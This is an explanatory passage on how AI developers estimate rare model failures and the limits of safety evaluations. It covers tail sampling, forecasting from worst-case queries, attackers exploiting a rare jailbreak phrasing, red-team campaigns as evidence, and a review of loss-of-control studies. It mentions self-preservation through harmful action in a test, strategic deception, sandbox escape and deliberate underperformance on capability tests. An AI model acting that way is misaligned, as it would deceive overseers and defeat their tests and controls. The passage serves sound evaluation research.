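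Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in steps, without needing the model's weights. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of replies, sample more prompts near those, and repeat, so a one-in-10,000 event becomes four steps of one in ten. They tested how often models give extremely long replies to artificial prompts built from a chosen language model's vocabulary. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's. The researchers say such figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

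*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not an altered one, and devotes more computation to half-written replies that seem likely to end in failure. The tester still has to choose the prompts.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Even if no reply fails in testing, some queries come closer to producing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures at a larger scale. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values:

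−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that 1 query in n reaches or exceeds, and C and k come from the fit. Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and 1 query in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

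In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same information.

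The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This is like forecasting results for many more patients at the same hospital. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. They expect the curve to extend that far. It might not if a very rare kind of query triggers a failure that can't be predicted from the ten worst test queries.

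### An adversary who searches

Reweighting and extrapolation both need a population of conversations that the tester can describe or sample. Somebody who searches for failures changes that population. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure comes from an odd phrasing that makes the model comply half the time, and one conversation in 5 million contains it by chance. An attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it in every conversation and post it online for others to use. The model would then fail in half of their conversations, even though it hasn't changed. Testers can use a random sample of contexts to estimate how often people trigger a weakness by chance, but not how often people will exploit it once they know about it.

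A person can find a rare failure just by repeating a request. If the request produces the failure once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who repeats it 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

Testers therefore have to search for failures as well, and the number of prompts they try is then a poor measure of the evidence. Kaur argues that a whole campaign counts as one trial, because an expert chooses each prompt after seeing the reply to the last. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the campaign separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail to break an acceptable model as an unsafe one, and a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much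 evidence about a one-in-1,000 harm. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models and still breaks 90% of unsafe ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail on an acceptable model.

A search for failures also can't show how often they occur. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because the testers searched in the wrong place.

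### Evidence about loss of control

Some severe harms could come from the model's own behaviour, without an attacker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to such harms, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers rated each study's external validity, meaning how well its findings would generalize to real settings. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 final ratings. Twenty-four were "proceed with caution", one was "insufficient", and none was "reasonable". The researchers also rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, and seven of those 25 ratings were "reasonable".

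The three raters were unanimous on only 60% of all scores, but this hardly affects the external validity result, where only two of the 75 individual ratings were "reasonable". One recurring problem was contrived scenarios. In a test of self-preservation, for example, the model faced a crisis in which only a harmful action would preserve its goal.

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. The researchers chose the studies partly for their influence, and the studies covered models only up to mid-2025. Because 24 of its 25 ratings are the same, the review also gives little help in deciding which studies to trust more.

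Better studies may not solve this problem. The researchers think scientists who behave responsibly may be unable to achieve high external validity when they test for the most dangerous properties. A hospital can run a silent trial on real patients, but nobody should let a model try to spread across the real internet to find out whether it can.

### Whether capability tests escape the problem

Developers can reply that many tests of dangerous capabilities don't need to be representative, because they measure what a model can do at its best. If a model writes a working exploit once, it is capable of writing one, however little the test resembled ordinary use. But a behaviour rate, such as the share of replies that contain a lie, is meaningful only for a specified population of conversations.

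The reply is right about positive results. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure produces a false success 1% of the time, a reproduced success raises the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of about 100. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in Chrome and V8, which is ample evidence that it can do such work, even if its success rate on other software is quite different.

A decision that a model is below a threshold usually depends on negative results. Anthropic's placement of Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, for example, is a claim about what the model can't do. But a model may fail a test because of poor prompts, weak tools, a small token budget or deliberate underperformance. Testers therefore have to match the most capable users rather than the average one, including people who will build better scaffolds after release. Uuk and colleagues count the quality of elicitation, meaning how well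 a test draws out an ability, as part of external validity.

Capability is also only part of the risk. A model that could escape from its sandbox but almost never tries is safer than one that often tries, but a capability test can't distinguish them. Uuk and colleagues focused on capabilities partly because there is still little research on what models are inclined to do.

When a test doesn't find an ability in a new model, the result is more convincing if the developer also runs the same procedure on a model known to have that ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. If testers elicit the ability in nine out of ten attempts with the known model and never with the new one, that is evidence that the new model lacks it, provided the new model isn't deliberately underperforming. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their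 testers succeed with them.
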